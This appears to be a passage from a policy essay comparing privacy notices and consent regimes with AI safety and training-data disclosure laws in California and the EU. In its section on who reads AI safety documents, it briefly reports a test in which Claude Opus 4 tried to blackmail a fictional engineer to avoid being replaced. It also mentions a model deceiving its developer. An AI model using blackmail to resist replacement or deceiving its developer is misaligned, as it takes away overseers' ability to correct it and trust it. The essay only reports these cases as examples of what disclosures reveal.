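*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that recommended practices for simplifying privacy notices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they thought they had. If length and bad writing caused the problem, these practices should have helped. The study used a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject people have good reason to keep private. Participants saw one of six notices with the same content, including one that followed all the recommended practices and one that followed none, while a control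 group saw a blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, so readers might suspect the result. He and Chilton anticipated this and circulated a draft of the paper to colleagues before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Chilton said afterwards that the notice had told people that the researchers would sell their answers and give them to insurance companies. Participants were "very pleased" with the policy, he said, and so were the people who saw the blank screen.

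A second experiment that the law school describes suggests that getting people to read would not be enough. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies on facial recognition and automated email analysis. Some read older, vague wording and others read explicit descriptions. There was evidence that they read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many believed they had authorised practices they considered highly intrusive, even when the text was too vague to show that they had.

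Other researchers are more hopeful. The Behavioural Insights Team's literature review, *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), lists summary tables, shorter texts and explanations at the moment of use among the promising techniques. Wagner also cites research in which a table significantly improved comprehension. American regulators had already adopted a model form for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley notices in 2009. Its table lists the reasons a company might share data, whether it does so, and whether the customer can limit the sharing. The form is optional, but a company that uses it correctly satisfies the law's rules on what a notice must contain.

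A table like this makes companies easier to compare, but it doesn't give customers more choices, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets them refuse only some transfers of their information to outside companies. Customers also have to notice the table. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it, and that the terms made no difference to whether those who read it bought the software.

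Walsh, Piwek and Ramokapane (2026), in *Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem*, explain why decades of redesigning privacy notices have achieved so little. Companies use different words for the same functions. They use notices both to inform users and to protect themselves from legal claims, and legal protection consistently takes priority. Data practices have also become too complex for any notice to convey. Walsh and colleagues recommend designing for the quick decisions people really make, using simple cues, and giving up on comprehensive technical disclosure to users.

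Two of these problems also apply to AI safety documents. In 2025 Anthropic ranked its safeguards by "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", so readers had to work out how the terms related before they could compare the three companies. Lawyers also have a reason to shape the wording, because a false statement or a broken promise can lead to a penalty under SB 53. But the advice to drop technical detail would be wrong here, because experts need the details of the tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

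### The case against mandated disclosure

The privacy results fit a broader argument by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They looked at disclosure rules in many fields, from mortgages to medical consent, and concluded that these rules routinely fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

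Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people can't absorb a complex disclosure, and that shortening it removes the information that made it useful. They add that even if every disclosure were short, there would be too many of them competing for a person's time. The two problems multiply, as McDonald and Cranor's figure of 244 hours shows. In an earlier article, from 2011, Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure rules often hurt the people they are meant to help.

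Critics writing in The Regulatory Review accept many of these points but think Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring disclosures that seem to work. *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad as iTunes License Agreements?* cites American laws that make companies report chemical releases and accident risks. Most residents can't interpret this information, but they can ask environmental groups and other experts to explain it. The critics also stress that these laws fill gaps in a system that already restricts pollution directly. In that respect, the comparison fits the EU, which imposes a duty to reduce risks, better than the American states, whose AI laws have few such rules to supplement.

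### How a few readers could protect everyone

Economists have a more exact version of the idea that experts can read for the rest of us. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of informed buyers can force sellers to offer everyone fair terms. A seller who can't tell which customers read the contract has to offer them all the same terms. If unfair terms would drive away enough readers, the seller does better by offering everyone fair terms.

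A simplified version shows how many readers this takes. Suppose a seller earns *m* on each sale, a fair term would cost *c* per sale, and a share *r* of buyers will leave if the term is missing. With the fair term, the seller earns *m* − *c* from every buyer. Without it, the seller earns *m* from the share 1 − *r* who stay. The fair term is worth offering only if

*m* − *c* > (1 − *r*)*m*, which simplifies to *r* > *c*/*m*.

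If the seller earns $50 a sale and a third of buyers read the terms (the share in one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples), it is worth offering a term that costs up to about $16.67. If 0.2% read them, as in the software study, the limit is 10 cents.

Bakos and colleagues ran a similar test using an estimate of the real cost of adding one term that buyers want, maintenance and support. They found that software companies would do better to lose every customer who reads the terms than to add maintenance and support. They thought this would probably remain true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers. They acknowledge that concern for reputation could still push sellers to offer better terms, but their study doesn't measure this effect.

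The expert-reader argument therefore fails in the market where researchers have tested it most directly, because a reader's only power there is to shop elsewhere. A reader of AI disclosures can have more influence. A journalist who finds something alarming in a model report can tell millions of people, and an attorney general can sue. In that case, the share of customers who read the disclosures hardly matters, as long as at least one competent person examines each document and can get others to act.

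Ben-Shahar answers this too, arguing that intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and don't need it. A consumer magazine can crash-test a car without reading anything from the manufacturer. This is partly true of AI, since researchers can test a model once it is on sale. But they can't test one that a company uses only internally, and they have no independent way to learn about an incident in which a model deceived its developer. In both cases, outside experts depend on what the law makes the company disclose.

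### Who reads AI safety documents

Expert readers have already acted on documents from AI companies. Tao and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority found OpenAI's privacy policy did not adequately explain how the company processed personal data, and that the case led to a €15 million fine. OpenAI said it would appeal. Tao and colleagues also found that AI companies edited their privacy policies mainly because of product launches and regulators' actions, though changes prompted by regulators often came late. These edits don't prove that the companies changed their conduct.

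Some journalists and watchdog groups read AI companies' safety documents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its model report described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced, and news organisations around the world covered it. In 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had to compare the company's documents to make this complaint.

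These three cases, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic, show that some people read the documents of the most famous companies. They are much weaker evidence of what share of all disclosures outsiders read, because a report that no outsider examined would not produce a news story. Software shoppers in the study by Bakos and colleagues were more likely to open the licences of smaller companies, perhaps because they already trusted large ones. Journalists have more reason to read the documents of large companies, because a problem at a little-known developer makes a smaller story, even if its model is just as dangerous.

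The documents are long. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages, nearly three times as many as its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. At roughly 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, the newer report would take a little over three hours to read.

Almost no customer will do that, but the burden on a specialist is modest. Suppose ten developers each published a report of that length every month. Reading all 120 would take about 384 hours a year, or less than ten working weeks, which is slightly less than an ordinary internet user would need to read every privacy policy at its 2021 length. So few companies build frontier models that an office with a few staff could manage the volume of disclosures that overwhelms consumers.

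Evaluating a report takes longer than reading it. An evaluator has to compare the tests with those in earlier reports, check them against the company's framework, and notice what is missing. If that took ten times as long as reading, the 120 reports would need about 3,800 hours, or roughly two people working full-time for a year. Between them, those two would have to understand biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, and people with those skills are expensive. Good analysis can also arrive too late to be useful. In California a company may publish its report on the day it releases the model, so experts who need two weeks will finish after customers have started using the model.

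### Reading with AI

Software can do some of this work, and researchers used it on privacy policies before modern chatbots existed. Wagner trained a language model on 115 policies that legal experts had labelled by hand, then used it to classify the content of more than 56,000, which would have been too expensive to do with lawyers. On a measure that counts both missed passages and false alarms, the model scored 90 out of 100 for recognising passages about what a company collects and 56 for passages about how long it keeps data. Today's models are far more capable and can read a long report in minutes.

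An earlier attempt at machine reading failed because it depended on companies' cooperation. In the early 2000s the web's main standards body recommended P3P, a format that let a browser compare a site's policy with the user's preferences. It relied on companies to write a second version of each policy in code, but no law required them to. Many of those that tried made errors, and by 2021 only 0.3% of policies mentioned P3P. A modern AI model can work from the ordinary text, so companies no longer have to write a coded version.

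A watchdog could use such a tool to list every promise in a safety framework, flag the ones a model report doesn't mention, and show what changed between two versions. The tool would then do much of the work that makes expert reading slow. It could not reveal a test result the company left out or establish that a published result is true. A person would still need to decide whether a gap is serious and persuade a regulator or a newspaper to care. AI also makes long documents easier to write, so reports may get longer as fast as the tools improve.

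Ordinary users could benefit too, because an AI assistant can now summarise a contract in seconds. Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that people fail to inform themselves mainly because contracts are hard to read and understand. But the shoppers in Marotta-Wurgler's study who read the licence bought the product anyway, and Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants felt bound by wording that a lawyer would reject. Summaries are unlikely to change much for people who see no alternative to clicking "agree".

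### Who pays the readers

Expert reading costs little compared with the revenue of the companies involved, but the market is unlikely to pay for it. Someone who spends a month finding a flaw in a safety framework bears the whole cost of work that benefits everyone, so economists would expect too few people to do it. News organisations can cover part of the cost by selling stories, which draws them to the most dramatic findings. Non-profit watchdogs usually depend on donors, who can lose interest or move to a cause they consider more urgent.

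If only a handful of groups read the disclosures closely, losing one could leave whole subjects unexamined. A group without anyone who understands biology may miss a weak test for biological weapons in every company's reports. The public could not easily notice the gap, because companies would keep publishing documents that looked the same. A developer that expected no expert scrutiny would also have less reason to write carefully.

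The laws differ in how far they rely on volunteers to read the disclosures. In California, the first person to read a model report closely may be a journalist or someone at a non-profit. The EU's AI Office has paid staff to assess the reports it receives, and New York's charge on large developers will give the state money to hire expert readers even if donors stop funding this work.

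## Consent fatigue and choices people do not have

Under notice and consent, someone who learns what a company does with data can agree, refuse or go elsewhere, and enough refusals should make the company change. The approach could fail even if everyone read every notice, because people may face too many decisions or have no acceptable alternative.

### Why consent does not scale

In *Murky Consent* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that people can't manage their own privacy through consent, however well companies explain their practices. Thousands of organisations collect data about each person, and a company that relies on consent under the GDPR must ask separately about each purpose. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years, but says he doesn't know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk from a single company, he would have to question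 its engineers, read its contracts with other companies and examine the data behind its algorithms.

Asking for consent less often creates a different problem. US law used to require a video service to get a customer's consent for each title it disclosed. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress let one consent cover everything a person watched for up to two years. Customers were interrupted less, but someone who would have kept a particular film private could easily forget that the earlier consent covered it.

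Solove also thinks bad consent does harm because of what it permits. He borrows from the philosopher Heidi Hurd the idea that consent works "moral magic", for example by turning a trespass into a dinner party. Once a person clicks "agree", a company may do things with data that would otherwise be wrong or illegal, even if the person didn't understand the question. Solove suspects that an explicit click can be worse than the American habit of treating silence as agreement, since a company with a record of express consent may feel entitled to do more. He doesn't offer measurements of this effect.

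He would keep consent all the same. Without it, he argues, the government would have to decide nearly every use of personal data, and some people are happy to trade their data for a discount. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", so that it gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would have four duties:

- It must ask in a way that suits the risk, without manipulation.
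- It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put people's interests ahead of its own.
- It must avoid unreasonable risk. Consent has no effect if it creates such a risk to individuals or to society.

Suppose a company adds a line about training AI on customers' data to its privacy notice. Many customers would click "agree", but under Solove's proposal their consent would be invalid if they could not reasonably have expected that use.

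This leaves the individual with little to do. Regulators and courts would decide what was reasonable, and Solove says the approach depends on rigorous enforcement. Companies would often not know in advance what the law allowed, which he considers an advantage because it would make them cautious. A small company without a legal department might disagree. His remedy would use rules about conduct to do much of what consent is meant to do.

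### Experiments with cookie banners

EU law requires websites to get consent before they store cookies that aren't strictly necessary, such as those that track people for advertising. Researchers can easily study consent by changing one feature of the resulting banners and counting the clicks.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German e-commerce site with 82,890 visitors. In the first, 37.1% of visitors responded to a consent banner in the bottom-left corner, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. The corner banner probably got more responses because it covered the text people had come to read. In another experiment, it made only a small difference whether the banner said that the site "uses cookies" or "collects your data". A link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

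Defaults mattered far more. Some visitors saw a list of purposes with every box already ticked, while others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Roughly a third of each group either accepted everything or declined everything. Among these visitors, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Records from about 2,000 other websites, supplied by the consent software company Cookiebot, showed a similar gap, with acceptance rates of 98.84% for ticked boxes and 5.59% for empty ones.

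The site assigned the two lists in rotation, so both groups should have had similar opinions about tracking. The default largely determined the result. If regulators enforced unticked boxes everywhere, tracking for advertising would fall sharply, and Utz and colleagues doubt that some businesses built on it could continue. Consent rules can therefore have a large effect, but the protection would come mostly from the regulator's choice of default and very little from people's informed decisions.

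A follow-up survey suggests why people click. Of 61 people who had responded to the banner, 44 said it annoyed them, 13 said they clicked out of habit, and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy (they could give more than one reason). Of 94 people who explained what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. These numbers are rough because very few visitors took the survey, but some people evidently believe they have no choice even when they can decline.

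Many real banners don't offer one. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the designs of 680 banners from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK, all built with software from five leading suppliers. They set three minimum conditions based on European law:

- The visitor must take a clear action to consent.
- Refusing everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything.
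- No optional box may start out ticked.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three requirements. Half had no button for refusing everything, and nearly a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. The true compliance rate was probably even lower, because Nouwens and colleagues did not check other legal requirements, such as whether the information was adequate.

They then gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted banners into the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Participants chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of their 1,280 answers, although the GDPR requires consent to be specific. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and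 mostly students. The much larger German study also found that design changes what people agree to.

Websites that earn money from tracking have a reason to choose the design that gets the most consent. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study that found manipulative designs (dark patterns) in the notices of 297 of 300 news sites. Regulators can punish such designs. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google after it made users click through to another page to refuse consent.

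Neither experiment directly measured consent fatigue, which would mean testing whether people think less about the hundredth banner than about the first. Visitors to the German site typically answered a simple banner in four or five seconds, which is consistent with either fatigue or indifference. Nouwens and colleagues say they can't tell whether their participants were tired of the question, uninterested in it or unable to answer it.

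### The EU's cookie reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One aim was to limit consent fatigue, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). The Commission proposed making websites obey a browser signal, so that a person could refuse tracking once instead of on every site.

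The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped that article in June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the decision to intensive lobbying and names Germany and Google as opponents of the article. A coalition has since asked the EU to reinstate it (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*).

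The Council agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for six listed purposes. One of these is measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

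The Council can't turn this into law alone. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date.

The Council's version would reduce the number of banners, but sites could still ask repeatedly. Someone who regularly visits 100 sites and always refuses could still get about 300 requests a year, because each site could ask every four months. A browser signal could prevent that if the law required websites to obey it. Solove doubts that software can weigh the risks and benefits of each use of data on a person's behalf, but he accepts that it could easily refuse everything.

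### Telling people about AI

Some AI rules resemble privacy notices because they inform people and leave them to decide what to do. The main European example is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, as Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains. Companies that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that use deepfakes must label them. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

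California has similar rules. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are children. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require businesses to notify people before using software to make significant decisions about them, such as decisions about jobs or loans. People will be able to opt out, with several exceptions. The GDPR already requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

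A sentence like "You are talking to an AI" avoids some of the problems of a privacy policy because it takes a second to read and requires no click. But people still have to notice it. In Utz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 49 people who had not responded to the cookie banner said they had not noticed it. This is only indirect evidence about AI notices, which may be more prominent or more interesting, but it suggests that regulators should pay attention to where a notice appears as well as what it says.

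Marks that only software can read may not inform anyone. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The mark could still help if the chat app detected it and displayed a label, so its value to the public depends on companies other than the one that made the image.

People may understand a notice and still have nothing useful to do with it. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* stresses that Article 50 requires transparency about AI rather than restricting it. A customer who learns that a bank's helpline is a chatbot can be more careful about trusting its answers, but Article 50 does not give the customer a right to speak to a person. Notice of an automated decision is more useful when the law also lets the person opt out or challenge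 the result.

The EU has taken a stricter approach to fake sexual images. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. That person may never have used the system, and labeling the image as fake doesn't replace their consent. The rule can give a third party the power to refuse because there is one identifiable person to ask.

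### Third parties who cannot refuse

No company could ask for consent from everyone who might suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Suppose a criminal uses a model made by Halden, the invented developer from earlier, to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients may never have heard of Halden, and the hospital may not be a customer. Declining Halden's terms of service would not have protected any of them. Privacy harms can also reach third parties, since a company can use one person's data to draw conclusions about another, but people can at least withhold some of their own data.

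SB 53 and similar laws don't ask the public for consent, so they can't cause consent fatigue. They also give Halden no reason to hide a "refuse" button, and they don't require each member of the public to judge how well several companies have tested their models for biological risks.

But individual refusal can put pressure on a company, and the AI laws don't provide for it. In the German experiment, hardly anyone who saw unticked boxes accepted tracking for every purpose. If the law enforced that default, websites would lose money or find another way to earn it. Halden would face no comparable pressure if the public disliked its safety framework.

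Halden's customers could leave, but they may not want to, because they get the benefit of the model while most of the risk falls on other people. Schwartz and Wilde's argument that a few careful buyers can secure fair terms for everyone depends on those buyers wanting the same terms as everyone else. A company choosing a model to write its software cares about price and quality, and it might choose the riskier model even after reading the whole safety report. Disclosure will therefore work only if regulators, courts or other institutions act on it for people outside the sale.

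This loss is smaller than it first appears, because individual refusal rarely worked without an institution behind it. Refusal did little under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, where companies could treat silence as agreement, and the cookie experiments suggest that it has a large effect mainly when a regulator sets the default. Without it, though, the AI laws are more exposed if institutions are weak. A person can refuse cookies even when the local regulator does not enforce the rules, but a hospital patient has no similar option, and SB 53 gives no official the power to stop Halden from releasing a model.

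### Publishing a risk as an excuse for taking it

Consent excuses a use of data because the person agreed to it. If a company argues that publishing a safety framework excuses a risk in the same way, the defence should fail in its simplest form. If the family of a patient who died in the hospital attack sued Halden, the company could reply that its framework had described the danger of cyberattacks for a year. But the patient never accepted that danger, and probably never saw the document. Complying with SB 53 also doesn't give a company immunity, because the law's duties add to those under other laws and don't relieve anyone of them.

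Under his fourth duty, Solove would make consent invalid where it creates an unreasonable risk to society. He points out that shoppers can choose to buy unhealthy food but can't consent to tainted food. He limits his argument to privacy, but it leads to the same conclusion by analogy. If even a person's real agreement can't excuse such a risk, a document on a company's website shouldn't excuse it either.

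A more modest defence is more likely to succeed. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether Halden took reasonable care. Halden could present its framework as evidence of a careful process and argue that other developers do much the same. Courts can consider an industry's usual practice without treating it as decisive. The family's lawyers could also use the framework to show that Halden had foreseen the risk, and to identify any promised test that Halden had skipped.

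Publication would then tend to help careful companies and hurt careless ones, as a legislature would want. The result would be worse if every large developer published a framework with similarly low standards. A judge with no training in AI might treat that common practice as a measure of reasonable care, and companies would in effect have written the standard by which courts judged them.

Customers are in a weaker legal position than people who have no dealings with Halden. A business that bought access to Halden's model after reading a warning about its flaws would find it harder to claim that Halden had misled it, and the contract might assign some of the risk to the buyer. Buying after reading a published warning is the closest equivalent to consent, but it doesn't bind the patients in the hospital.

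Outside court, a company could say that it had told everyone about a risk and nobody had objected. Officials might find this persuasive, particularly if they had received the framework and done nothing. Yet SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve a framework, so their silence is not permission. Legislators could make this clearer by stating in the law that publishing a framework is not evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

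## What companies have to say, and what they may keep secret

Expert readers can only work with what a company writes down, and a privacy policy can contain little definite information. For *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016), Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues collected vague words from 15 privacy policies and sorted them into four kinds: conditions ("as necessary"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). They asked people to compare pairs of statements and used the answers to rank the words by how vague they made a sentence. In further surveys, people became less willing to share personal information as the wording grew vaguer.

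Companies still have a good reason to write vaguely. "We may share some information with certain partners" is true whether a company shares one address or sells its whole database, so nobody can prove it false.

Policies are even harder to compare if each company chooses its own format. One company may list the kinds of data it collects, while another lists its reasons for collecting data. If the second company's policy doesn't mention location data, a reader can't tell whether the company doesn't collect any or left it out of the policy.

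### A law that asks the wrong question

California has taken the same free-form approach to AI training data. AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The law covers systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, and unlike SB 53, it applies to companies of any size.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws like this one. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the facts companies must disclose. The enforcement gap is between the written duty to disclose and what makes companies comply accurately. The impact gap is between publishing the information and changing what companies do or what the public understands.

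Copyright is the paper's clearest example of the first gap. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained its model on one of her drawings. AB 2013 requires the company to say whether its datasets include "any data protected by copyright, trademark, or patent". Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, and developers train on much of the internet, so the answer will nearly always be yes. The illustrator could have guessed that, and she still won't know whether the company used her drawing.

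She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a particular work and learn whether it was in the training data. They found no current policy that requires this. The summary might help her a little by naming a dataset and when it was collected, as *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. She could then look for her drawing in that dataset, if the public can search it.

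Membership access would have its own problems. A search for exact matches would miss an edited copy of a picture or a paraphrase of a text. Testing the finished model is also unreliable, because a model can memorise a work without reproducing it, and can produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Someone would have to inspect the training data itself to confirm that a work was not in it.

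Even a lawsuit may not settle the matter quickly. In September 2026 a federal judge heard that Meta had named only nine magazine issues, over a 17-year period, as training material, and called that number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the illustrator won't get any money even after proving that a company used the drawing.

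AB 2013 is more useful to buyers. A legislative committee supported it partly so that Californians could make informed purchases, and a hospital choosing a model might learn something useful from even a general statement that the developer trained it on medical research. But someone who wants to know whether the data represent the population fairly would need a large random sample of the data, which the law doesn't require.

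The bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues report that, after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers. Those changes made the bill easier to pass but removed much of the detail that a creator or an auditor could have used.

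### Weak penalties and safe answers

AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it or set a penalty. Enforcement will probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can't collect those penalties, and can sue only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. The illustrator would therefore need to show that she lost money because the company didn't make the disclosure. Showing that it used her drawing wouldn't be enough.

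An honest summary can also be expensive for the company, because copyright owners can use it as evidence. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, which equals the maximum penalty for 60 disclosure violations. The comparison is uncertain because a court might count many violations, but a developer that expects copyright suits still has a clear reason to disclose as little as it can.

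California's Justice Department has requested funds to monitor and enforce the duty, according to Popular AI. Shen and colleagues doubt that such efforts achieve much, and compare AI disclosures to food labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

Even with strict enforcement, a customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books in training data has no alternative to buy if every good model was trained on them. Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule by disclosing too much. When American food makers had to declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for listing it than for omitting it. An AI developer can likewise say that its data may contain every sensitive category the rule lists.

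### California's blank page and Europe's form

Google's statement under AB 2013 comes close to this. It says that datasets "may include or reference" protected material, and that "some" contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. "May" and "some" would both fit in Bhatia and Breaux's list of vague terms. The statement covers Google's generative AI across products as different as Search, YouTube and Pixel phones, so a reader can't tell which data went into which product.

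OpenAI posted a short document listing public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three companies, including some on how it acquired and processed data, and tried to address every item in the law. But Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect creators or change how companies train models.

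The EU also requires a public summary of training data, but it supplies the form. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template with the same items in the same order for every provider.

| | California AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The company chooses | Standard form |
| Covers | Generative AI systems available to Californians | General-purpose models on the EU market |
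| Amount of data | General ranges allowed | Fixed ranges for each type of data |
| Web sources | Sources or owners of datasets | List of the most heavily scraped domains |
| Copyright | Whether the data include any protected work | Steps taken to respect owners' objections to data mining |
| Enforcer | None named | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under another law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

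The list of domains is the most useful addition. A provider has to name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by how much content it took from each, though smaller companies can name fewer. A provider that scraped a million domains would have to name 100,000. A newspaper could probably find its own site on the list and ask for payment.

The EU form makes companies easier to compare and narrows the specification gap for large publishers, but it does little for individual creators like the illustrator. Her portfolio site, with perhaps 50 pictures, would almost certainly fall in the other 90%. If she had posted the drawing on a large art platform, she might find the platform on the list, but not whether the company had taken her drawing from it.

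The EU duty to provide a summary began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Shen and colleagues support the EU's use of a standard form but say it is not yet clear whether the form requires enough information.

### Scoring companies on the same questions

Researchers can put companies' disclosures into a common format when a law doesn't require one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published by a Stanford-led team in October 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item they disclose adequately. The indicators cover how a model is made (including its data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

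In 2023 the average score for ten companies was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 for 14 companies in May 2024, then fell to about 40 for 13 companies in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports, and some companies disclosed facts they had never published before. The 2025 edition used more demanding indicators and a different group of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the industry became more secretive by the same amount. The range from 14 to 95 within a single year is better evidence, because all those companies faced the same questions, and it suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice.

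A high score on the index means a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe or its data lawful. Shen and colleagues, some of whom also work on the index, note that it isn't clear what each of its data indicators is meant to achieve, such as better privacy or stronger copyright protection. The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for showing what their disclosures should accomplish.

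### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a limited disclosure, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI has argued that the law takes its property, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

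The property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because a company keeps it secret. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case involving the pesticide maker Monsanto that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that its choice of datasets and its ways of using them are trade secrets, and that publishing them would destroy their value. AB 2013, unlike SB 53, has no exemption for trade secrets.

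Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any secret worth protecting. If xAI had invented an unusually good way of filtering data, it could say that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh also thinks xAI is unlikely to succeed in claiming that California has taken its property outright, since he knows of no case in which a company has won that argument about a trade secret.

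xAI's alternative claim is that the law regulates its secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Here a court would weigh the economic harm, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. California can reply that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that companies are free to stay away. This reply is weaker for models released before the law passed, because xAI can't now withdraw them from the past. On the other hand, AI regulation was so new when xAI was founded that the company had little basis for assuming that no such rules would follow.

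The free speech argument matters more for other AI laws. A law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny:** The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** For commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
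- ***Zauderer* review:** A company can be required to state facts that are uncontroversial, if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says California is targeting its views, because a supporter of the bill had hoped that disclosure would expose bias in training data. California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product, and that they help people compare systems.

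Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from his ruling. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it informs people who are choosing between models, and that nothing in its text is aimed at influencing what those models produce, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

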